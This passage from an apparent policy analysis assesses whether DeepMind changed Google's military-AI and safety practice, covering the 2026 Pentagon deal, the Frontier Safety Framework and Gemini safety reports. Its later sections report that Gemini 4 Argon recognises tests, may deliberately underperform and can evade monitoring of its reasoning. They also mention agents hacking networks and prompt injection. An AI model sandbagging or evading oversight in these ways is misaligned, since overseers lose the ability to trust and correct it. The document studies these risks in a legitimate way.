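| Technology likely to cause overall harm, unless the benefits substantially outweigh the risks | Kept as a test for all work |
| Weapons | Removed |
| Surveillance that violates international norms | Removed |
| Technology whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights | Replaced by a promise to stay consistent with them |

In 2018, Google included weighing benefits against risks in only one of its four exclusions. In 2025, it made this the main rule. The change is considerable because a manager who wants a contract can usually find benefits that outweigh the risks, whereas the old ban on weapons applied regardless of the benefits.

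Hassabis gave his reasons in Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025). He said language models had become widely available and many were now a commodity. He also said Western democratic values were under threat, and Google was "duty bound" to help where it was "uniquely suited". He still opposed lethal autonomous weapons, though he noted that some countries were building them.

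These reasons do not fit together very well. If comparable models are available elsewhere, an army gains little from Google's, but if Google is uniquely suited to help, its refusal would still matter. Hassabis could reply that Google is especially good at defending against cyber and biological attacks, the example he gave. But Google did not need to remove the ban on weapons to work with the military on cybersecurity, because it had expressly allowed itself to do so in 2018.

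Hassabis also told Axios that "our values and our intent has not changed". This could be true, because a person can keep the same values and decide that the world now calls for different rules. Turner's *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* attributes a stronger statement to him, that nothing had changed about Google's principles. That is harder to defend, because Hassabis had announced the change himself.

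### The Pentagon agreement

In January 2026, managers told Google DeepMind's staff that Google was "leaning more" into national security work, according to a Business Insider report cited in TelecomLive's *Google sent ‘clear message’ to employees worried about Pentagon deals*. Claw Times, citing the same report, adds that Hassabis said he was "very comfortable" with the approach.

Google signed the agreement at 4 p.m. on Monday 27 April, a person familiar with it told Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). According to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* (2026), it amended an existing contract worth $200 million. About three million Pentagon personnel could already use Gemini on unclassified systems, The Next Web reports. Google has now extended this to classified networks, on these reported terms:

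- The Pentagon may use the models for "any lawful government purpose".
- The models are "not intended for, and should not be used for" mass surveillance within the United States, or autonomous weapons that lack appropriate human oversight and control.
- Google cannot veto a lawful use.
- Google will adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

Experts told Nolan that the second term places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. The word "lawful" is also a weaker limit than it seems, because American agencies can legally buy personal data from commercial brokers, and an AI system could combine the data into a detailed picture of someone's life. Critics call this mass surveillance, but it requires no court approval.

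A Google spokesperson told Bloomberg that the agreement gives the Pentagon access through an API, an interface that lets other software send requests to a model. A company can normally monitor such requests for misuse, but Google probably can't on a classified network. A researcher at Google DeepMind told Nolan that staff feared uses they could not see or verify. The researcher said that models like Gemini are still too large and slow to run on a drone, and was more worried about the precedent for later systems.

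Google defended the agreement in a memo telling staff that it "proudly" works with the American military. It can also point out that most of its competitors accepted similar terms, and that refusing could have brought legal and commercial trouble. Google withdrew from a Pentagon contest to develop drone swarms, which suggests that its internal reviews can still stop some projects. It distinguishes general access to its models from building particular weapons, but The Next Web notes that this distinction means much less on a classified network, because Google will not know when a general-purpose model becomes part of a weapon.

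### Protests and resignations

More than 580 employees signed an open letter urging Pichai to refuse the agreement. The Next Web dates the letter to the day before Google confirmed the deal, which would be the day the deal was signed. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, places the letter after the deal, but Bloomberg describes researchers protesting while the deal was being worked out. Later counts of signers range from over 600 to around a thousand. Knowledge Hub Media's *The Pentagon’s New AI Deal with Google* says the signers included more than 20 directors and vice presidents. Andreas Kirsch, a scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote that he felt "incredibly ashamed" to work there (IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*).

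The 2018 protest was much larger, though Google was less than half its present size. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that Google had since closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organising harder. Layoffs had also weakened the staff's position. Many employees had not heard about the agreement because Google did not announce it internally.

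Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, tried to change the contract before Google signed it. He helped organise a petition in which about 250 colleagues asked Dean to oppose an unrestricted deal. He then wrote 25 pages of contract language and rules for oversight. His draft ruled out autonomous targeting without human control and the profiling of people who were not under suspicion. It also created a seven-member review body that could delay a contract by up to ten days, with two seats for the cloud division. Google's executives could overrule this body, but the company's AI staff would learn of it from a yearly report.

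Turner sent the proposal to Hassabis in April, and Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff. Junior staff looked at it, but by Turner's account the senior staff did not answer him before Google signed. He left on 9 June without another job. René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Google's Android software, also resigned over the agreement and said that management had "lost its moral compass". Turner knew of nobody else who had left because of it.

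Turner thinks Dean could have stopped the agreement by threatening to leave. He infers that Dean never made the threat, because Google would otherwise have won at least some binding limits. That inference puts too much weight on the outcome, because the Pentagon was demanding the same broad language from everyone and Dean could have pressed hard and still got nothing. Dean had already signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, which was more than any other senior Google executive did in public. When he left in August, he said he wanted more freedom for scientific work, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), and did not mention the Pentagon.

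Whether Dean, Hassabis and Legg broke their 2018 pledge depends on how one interprets it. A defender can say that selling a general-purpose model without forbidding a use is different from supporting that use. Turner replies that the Pentagon openly wants autonomous weapons and that Google has given up its power to object. No public evidence shows that Gemini operates such a weapon, so a literal breach is unproven. But all three promised not to support these weapons, and Google, where they work or until recently worked, could not find out whether it was supporting them.

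In London, the agreement led some of Google DeepMind's staff to seek recognition for a union. Fortune (2026) reports that 98% of the Communication Workers Union members at the laboratory who voted backed the bid. The staff seeking recognition want the American and Israeli armed forces to stop using Google's AI. Their drive originated in February 2025, when Google removed the exclusions. By August 2026 Google had declined to recognise the union voluntarily and had offered talks through ACAS, Britain's conciliation service. In those talks, the two sides disagreed about which employees the union should represent.

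### What other developers accepted

OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon agreed on similar terms to let the Pentagon use their technology on classified networks. OpenAI removed a general ban on military use from its rules in January 2024, thirteen months before Google dropped its own exclusions.

Google seems to have accepted weaker limits than OpenAI did. Both companies claim the same red lines, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), but OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Nolan that OpenAI's contract also appeared to guarantee some protection against domestic surveillance, while Google's did not. He cautioned that OpenAI has made less of its contract public, so other clauses could undo that protection. OpenAI's agreement drew a stronger backlash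 at first. Customers boycotted ChatGPT, at least one senior employee resigned, and Altman apologised for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic".

Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Pentagon then designated it a supply-chain risk and told the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products within six months. Anthropic sued, and according to Knowledge Hub Media, split court decisions left it shut out of Defense Department contracts but free to serve other agencies.

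Anthropic's case shows that a leading developer could refuse in 2026, so Google's managers had a choice. It also shows them the risk of refusing. A $200 million contract is trivial for Google, but the designation Anthropic received could have threatened Google's cloud business with every company that sells to the Pentagon. A Google without DeepMind would have faced the same pressure, and nothing Microsoft or Amazon did suggests that it would have resisted.

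### Did DeepMind delay the change?

DeepMind's leaders may have slowed Google's move into military AI, but the memory of the Maven revolt explains the evidence just as well. Hassabis and Legg had opposed military use since before the sale, Suleyman helped to vet projects, and Google kept its ban for six years and eight months, dropping it later than OpenAI did. But Nolan reports that the revolt left Google wary of defence projects in general. In March 2026 some Pentagon officials were reportedly still reluctant to rely on Google because it had abandoned Maven.

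The length of the ban is weak evidence in any case. Imagine that Google alone would have had a 25% chance of dropping it in any given year, and that DeepMind's influence cut the chance to 20%. The ban would then last five years on average instead of four. Google actually dropped it in the seventh year, and the probability of that is

0.75⁶ × 0.25 ≈ 0.044 without DeepMind's influence

0.80⁶ × 0.20 ≈ 0.052 with it

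An investigator who started out 50% confident that DeepMind had this influence would end up 54% confident. These numbers are invented, but one ban with one end date can't provide much evidence about a one-year delay.

The alternative reading, which needs the fewest assumptions, is that DeepMind made no difference. Google's wider staff forced the company out of Maven, Google's cloud division helped to write the Principles, and nearly all of Google's competitors had reached the same position by 2026. When Google DeepMind employees objected in 2024 and 2026, they won less than Google's staff had in 2018. DeepMind's ban did not prevent Maven or keep DeepMind's technology from armies later.

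DeepMind's leaders may have made it easier for Google to drop the ban. Hassabis was a Nobel laureate who had signed the pledge against autonomous weapons, and he had once insisted on a ban on military use. Employees and the public could see from his name on the 2025 post that even he thought the old rule was out of date. A post from the head of the cloud division would have been much less reassuring. Still, the removal angered many engineers and started the union drive. Google would probably have gone ahead without his signature, so at most he made it easier to carry out a decision that others wanted anyway.

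Documents inside Google could separate these possibilities.

| Evidence | What it would support |
|---|---|
| A proposal to drop the exclusions before 2025 that Hassabis or Legg blocked | Delay |
| Records of Suleyman's group rejecting a contract on his objection | Delay |
| A draft of the 2018 Principles that excluded weapons before anyone at DeepMind had commented | No difference |
| Messages asking Hassabis to sign the 2025 post because staff trusted him | An easier change |

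Knowing how the 2014 clause ended would also help. The clause must have been constraining Google if Google had to offer DeepMind something substantial to remove it, but probably was not if it lapsed unnoticed in a corporate restructuring. Hassabis denies that he traded it for computing power, but he has not said publicly when or how it ended.

For now, the second reading is the most likely, though the third is probably also true to a small degree. If a proposal had been blocked, Hassabis would have had good reason to say so, particularly after his own staff accused him of abandoning his principles. When he defended the 2025 change, he spoke of committees and of having the right people in senior positions, but he gave no example of a contract that they had stopped.

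### Finding

Google adopted a ban on AI for weapons in 2018, removed it in 2025, and agreed in 2026 to let the Pentagon use its models for any lawful government purpose. Without DeepMind, Google would very probably have adopted a similar ban after the employee revolt over Project Maven and signed a similar agreement in 2026. DeepMind therefore made little difference, though it may have prolonged the ban by some months, and Hassabis may have made its removal slightly easier to defend. Confidence is fairly high about 2026, because most of Google's competitors accepted such terms without owning DeepMind. Confidence is moderate about 2018, because Google has not disclosed who drafted the AI Principles that contained the ban, and low about any delay in between.

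## Safety practice after the 2023 merger

Hassabis and Legg spent nine years inside Google without control of its main products. The April 2023 merger put Hassabis in charge of Google's most important AI models, so what Google did afterwards is a better test of whether having DeepMind's founders in the company helped.

### Why Google merged the laboratories

By early 2023 Google was trying to catch up with OpenAI by paying two laboratories to develop large language models. This was expensive, and the laboratories competed for the same chips and engineers. Pichai said that combining them into one team, backed by Google's computing power, would speed up progress and help Google build more capable systems safely.

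Hassabis gained the most authority, while Dean became chief scientist but no longer ran a laboratory. Hassabis's laboratory developed Gemini, the family of models that began to replace Google's earlier ones in Bard in December 2023. In April 2024 Google moved its responsible AI teams from Google Research into Google DeepMind, to bring them closer to the people building the models. In October it moved the team behind the Gemini app there too.

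The merger could have made Google either safer or less safe. Demis Hassabis, who had warned about AGI for years, could now order a test or delay a model without persuading another part of the company. But he was also responsible for catching up with OpenAI, which every delay made harder.

The merger also removed the best comparison for judging DeepMind. Until 2023, an assessor could compare it with Google Brain, which had the same owner. Since then, people from both laboratories have worked on the same models, so assessors have to use companies such as Microsoft and Meta instead, which differ from DeepMind in many more ways than Brain did.

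### The Frontier Safety Framework

In May 2024 Google DeepMind published a Frontier Safety Framework, which it has since revised three times. It aims to decide in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous, then test for them before the public can use the model. The April 2026 version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), calls the most serious thresholds critical capability levels. A model reaches the hacking threshold if it helps attackers enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. It reaches the highest threshold for AI research if it can fully automate the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, at about the same cost.

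The process has five steps:

1. Google identifies the dangers. It currently lists four areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and AI that speeds up AI research or escapes human control.
2. Before a new frontier model's first release outside the company, Google tests what the model could do without safeguards. Alert thresholds are meant to give a warning before a model reaches a critical level.
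3. Google adds safeguards. Some protect the weights from theft, while others, such as training the model to refuse requests and monitoring its users, limit what people can do with it.
4. Google tests the safeguards and estimates the remaining risk. If the model has reached a critical level, staff must also write a safety case, a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.
5. An internal "governance function" decides whether to accept that risk.

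The revisions have gradually given more space to the danger that worried Legg. When Google reported on Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it still described its approach to misaligned AI as exploratory. The April 2026 version added lower thresholds, called tracked capability levels, including one for loss of control. A model reaches that level if it understands its own situation and can evade basic oversight so well that Google can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control.

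The framework also has large gaps. When Google judges the risk of misuse, it may consider what other companies have already released. If a rival's public model is just as capable and has weaker safeguards, Google can conclude that its own model adds little danger. Similarly, Google can consider its security sufficient if it matches the protection that others give to comparable models.

Judging a release only by the harm it adds is sensible for a single decision, but it works badly if every developer does it. Suppose three developers have equally dangerous models. The first release would cause 100 units of harm, and each later one would add 5. The first release is hard to defend, but after it the other two developers can each justify their own by pointing to the small amount of harm it would add. The least careful developer therefore sets the standard for the others. Google acknowledges part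 of this problem in its safety framework, which says that some safeguards do society much less good unless the whole industry adopts them.

The rules are also weaker for internal use and development than for external release. Google has to reduce the risk of misuse to an acceptable level only before an external release. For loss of control, the requirement also covers high-risk internal use, but not further development. So a dangerous result does not by itself oblige Google to stop training a more powerful model. Outsiders also cannot tell who would make the decision, because the one-paragraph section on governance names no person or committee.

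Google would probably have written such a framework without DeepMind, though later. Anthropic and OpenAI had already published theirs in 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies, including Google, promised to publish one, and Microsoft, Amazon and Meta had all done so by February 2025. DeepMind's leaders may therefore have brought Google's framework forward by about nine months. They probably influenced its contents more than its timing. Meta's first framework covered only hacking and chemical and biological weapons, and without Legg, Google would probably have paid less attention to models that evade oversight.

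### Gemini's safety documents

On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to subscribers and developers, but it did not publish a model card until 16 April, even though its own researchers had invented model cards. The company called the release experimental, the same word it had used for Bard. In the card's May update, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google still put off the detailed technical report until after the models became generally available.

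That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments, which included reporting publicly on the capabilities and risks of its models. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI, organised the letter. The commitments set no deadline for each model, which Google could cite in its defence. But a safety document is most useful before people start relying on a model, and for 22 days users had only Google's assurance that this one was safe.

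Google's failure to publish the model card on time counts against the view that putting Hassabis in charge made the company more careful. He controlled the laboratory that made the model, and publishing the card on time would have taken very little effort.

Google's safety documents later improved. It published a separate report on Gemini 3 Pro's frontier risks, and its October 2026 safety report on Gemini 4 Argon ran to 217 pages. But Google DeepMind became less willing to publish its research, and reportedly placed a six-month embargo on strategic papers. Outsiders therefore learned more about the risks of finished models but less about how the laboratory made them.

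Independent experts have rated Google DeepMind below its two main American rivals on safety. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2018 pledge against autonomous weapons, has a panel of experts grade AI companies on safety. In July 2025 the panel gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−. In December it gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, while Meta and xAI were among the companies with a D. No company got better than a D for its plans to prevent AI from causing an existential catastrophe.

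If a Google without DeepMind would have resembled Meta, these grades suggest that DeepMind's influence raised Google's grade by about one letter. The inference is weak because Google had an ethics team and a stronger tradition of publishing research before the merger, and Meta's leaders chose to release model weights openly. The grades also depend heavily on what each company discloses.

### Hassabis's proposal for a standards body

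In his 2026 essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposed a standards body for the most advanced AI developers. He wanted it to be part of the American government and work somewhat like FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that supervises American stockbrokers. The body would use models' scores on technical tests to decide which companies counted as frontier developers, and would keep those tests up to date. At first, the companies would voluntarily share models with it for up to 30 days before release.

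Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, welcomed the plan. Nate Soares of MIRI was disappointed that it called for a body to decide whether models were dangerous but did not explain what to do with the dangerous ones. Other critics noted that a company could avoid review by keeping a model unreleased and using it internally to build a stronger one. Google's own framework has a similar weakness. Connor Leahy, who runs an AI safety company, objected to giving industry any regulatory power and said governments should prohibit superintelligence.

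The plan did allow for a slowdown. Hassabis wrote that the field was not giving itself enough time to solve the technical problems, and that the body could coordinate a slower pace among the leading developers if the situation became serious enough. This fits his remark in January that it might be a good thing that AI was not advancing faster. He seems to favor a joint slowdown and has not offered to slow Google down alone. This is defensible, because a company that pauses by itself may hand the lead to a less careful one. It is also convenient for the head of a laboratory that is behind, since an agreed slowdown would hold back OpenAI and Anthropic too.

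He returned to the subject at a conference in Dublin on 14 October 2026, after becoming chairman. According to The Indian Express, he called recent incidents in which AI agents hacked into companies' networks "early warning shots". He said the incidents had not been major because the systems were not yet very powerful, but that they could become major within a couple of years unless companies and governments did more to secure the systems. He wanted an international standards body and a certification process proportionate to the risks. According to NDTV, he also thought developers should probably test new models first in sandboxes (closed test environments) with no internet connection.

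This last suggestion is more useful than the general warning, because a laboratory can adopt it without waiting for a treaty. At the same event, the European Union's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, complained that competition left AI companies spending too little time and money on testing. She was describing the whole industry, but Google DeepMind under Hassabis had been competing in it for more than three years.

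### August 2026 as a partial test

Hassabis has argued that influential people protect safety better than formal structures do. If his influence made Google more careful, Google should have become less careful after he gave up day-to-day control on 5 August 2026. The Free Press Journal reports that Kavukcuoglu took charge of Gemini, frontier research and the Gemini app. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* quotes Pichai's memo announcing the change: "We have to accelerate all this work."

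| Matter | While Hassabis was chief executive | After August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First release of a leading model | Subscribers and developers got Gemini 2.5 Pro on the first day | Vetted cyber defenders got Gemini 4 Argon first |
| Safety documents | 22 days late for Gemini 2.5 Pro; a separate risk report for Gemini 3 Pro | A 217-page report with Argon's wider release |
| Safety rules | Four versions of the framework | The same framework, applied to Argon |
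| Team assessing Gemini's risks | Inside Google DeepMind | In Google's global affairs organisation |

The last change is the most worrying. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported in late August that Google would move a responsibility team of about 90 people out of DeepMind in early September. The move would bring the team closer to Google's government lobbyists, and some employees feared it would lose independence and get worse at finding risks in new models. The team's work includes chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, according to Darth Sahara's *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026).

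The move to global affairs may leave the people who assess Gemini's dangers freer to criticise it, since they won't report to the manager who has to deliver it. But global affairs is responsible for how governments see Google, so it has its own reason to prefer reassuring answers. In 2024 Google said that responsible AI teams belonged near the people who build the models. Two years later, less than a month after Hassabis stepped back, it moved a large team away from them.

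Argon looks much more reassuring. Google announced it on 30 September 2026 and gave it first to organisations in its Fairwind Program for trusted cyber defenders, according to Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026). The model can find serious flaws in software without human help and write the repairs, which also makes it potentially useful to criminals. Google planned to offer it next to paying developers and subscribers to its most expensive plan. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet* lists four areas in which Google wanted stronger safeguards before a wider release:

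- misuse by people
- prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in material the model reads
- monitoring for misaligned behaviour
- the security of the sandboxes

Google gave the trusted defenders and its own teams a version of Argon without the usual restrictions on hacking. That is reasonable if the defenders are well chosen, because they need to find flaws before attackers do. It also means the first users had the most dangerous version.

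The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon* quotes Google promising to make the model available to developers, businesses and consumers "as soon as possible". Google lifted the restriction about two weeks later. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presented Google's safety approach on 13 October, the day before Hassabis spoke in Dublin.

### What Google reported about Argon

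Google's tests could not rule out that Argon, without safeguards, was approaching the critical levels for hacking and for help with biological weapons, or the tracked level for evading human oversight. The blogger thezvi quotes these results in *Gemini 4 Argon* and says that Google added safeguards in response, including a system for monitoring AI agents. Google also avoids training the model directly against the monitors that read its reasoning, since that could teach it to hide its intentions. This is good practice, and probably a sacrifice for Google, because training against the monitors would be an easy way to get better-looking results.

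Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers independent outside testing and the possibility that the model recognises a test and deliberately does badly. It also assesses how much of Google's AI research is now done by AI, and concludes that some parts are becoming automated, with people still involved, but that the research as a whole has not sped up significantly.

The report is long but not easy to check. According to thezvi, Google often gave scores without explaining what they meant, and sometimes changed which older Gemini model it compared Argon with, so that Argon always won. Argon also recognised tests much more often than earlier models, which makes its good behaviour in them less convincing. The same review found that Argon could often evade monitoring of its reasoning when it had a reason to, though doing so made it worse at hard tasks. Still, the report gives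 critics 217 pages to work with, and the public had nothing comparable when Gemini 2.5 Pro came out.

### What else changed at the same time

Several senior departures complicate the comparison. ITPro's *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis steps aside amid Google leadership shake-up* reports that Dean left on the same day as the reshuffle, along with three senior colleagues, including Oriol Vinyals, a technical lead on Gemini. If Google's conduct changed after August, their departures might explain the change as well as Hassabis's move does.

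Nolan reports that Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed several release deadlines by August, and that three engineers blamed Google's failure to prioritize coding. The delays are therefore poor evidence that Hassabis was holding models back for safety. They also put his successor under more pressure to release something soon.

Outside pressure, however, would have given Google good reasons to publish a long report that autumn whoever ran the laboratory. Thezvi reports in *AI #188* that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had been involved in security incidents during tests, and that OpenAI withdrew a planned model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of alignment failures. Pichai signed a voluntary White House accord on AI safety just before the Argon announcement. Google was also voluntarily giving the American government access to models before release. The European Commission gained new powers over AI companies in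 August and asked all the big developers to describe their safety measures.

Before Google restricted a release, Anthropic had already limited access to its Mythos models because they could help hackers. A Google without DeepMind could have copied this, and its lawyers would probably have insisted on it after a summer of hacking incidents.

The date Hassabis gave up his title may also be a poor dividing line for this test. Google said in August that it had already begun training Gemini 4, so many decisions about Argon probably came before the change. Hassabis also remains chairman and still advises the laboratory. But a source told Axios that Kavukcuoglu had been more formally involved in recent releases than Hassabis, and one engineer told Nolan that Google had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time. If so, Hassabis had lost much of his control before he gave up the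 title. Google denies that he was absent or that power was moving to California.

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how little two observations can settle about whether Hassabis's authority had been protecting safety work at Google. Suppose an investigator starts with a 50% chance that it had. The chance of the responsibility team being transferred soon after he stepped back might be 30% if his authority had been protecting safety work and 15% if it had not. Learning of the transfer raises the investigator's estimate to 67%. The chance of a restricted release of Argon might be 80% if Google had just lost his protection and 90% if the protection had never mattered, so learning of the release lowers the estimate only to 64%. The transfer deserves more weight than the release because outside events made a cautious release likely in either case.

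### A seat at the table or a product division

People who think the merger helped can point to the safety staff's access to product development. Before 2023, DeepMind's safety researchers could write an excellent paper about a danger without affecting any product. After the merger, their laboratory built Google's main model, and their concerns about evasive AI became part of the tests the model had to pass through. The rule against training on the monitors is a small example of safety research shaping how Google builds a product.

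The opposite view is that Google absorbed DeepMind and used it to serve its business. The laboratory took over the Gemini app, had to keep pace with OpenAI, and delayed research papers to protect the business. The Pentagon agreement went ahead while Hassabis ran DeepMind. Some employees told Axios that the loss of the chief executive's title further reduced the unit's influence, though Google told Nolan that the unit would keep separate leadership and freedom over its research.

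Both descriptions can be true, because a product division can employ very good safety engineers. They differ on whether safety staff ever stopped or seriously delayed something Google wanted to sell. No such case is publicly known from Hassabis's time as chief executive. The nearest example since then is Argon's restricted start, which lasted about two weeks, in a year when Google's rivals were being at least as careful. DeepMind's role in Google's decisions seems to have improved how Google tests and monitors its models, but to have had much less effect on whether it releases them.

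### Finding

Google put Hassabis in charge of its main AI models in 2023. It then adopted and extended a safety framework, published Gemini 2.5 Pro's safety information late, and reported on later models much more fully. Without DeepMind, Google would probably have had a simpler framework by early 2025, and it would probably have restricted a model like Argon in 2026 because its rivals and several governments had become more cautious. DeepMind's leaders seem to have led Google to produce its framework somewhat earlier and to give more attention in it to loss of human control, but there is no sign that they slowed Google's model releases. Confidence in the conclusion about the framework is moderate because other large companies offer a fair comparison. Confidence about Hassabis's personal influence is low because only a few months have passed since August 2026 and so much else changed that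 summer.
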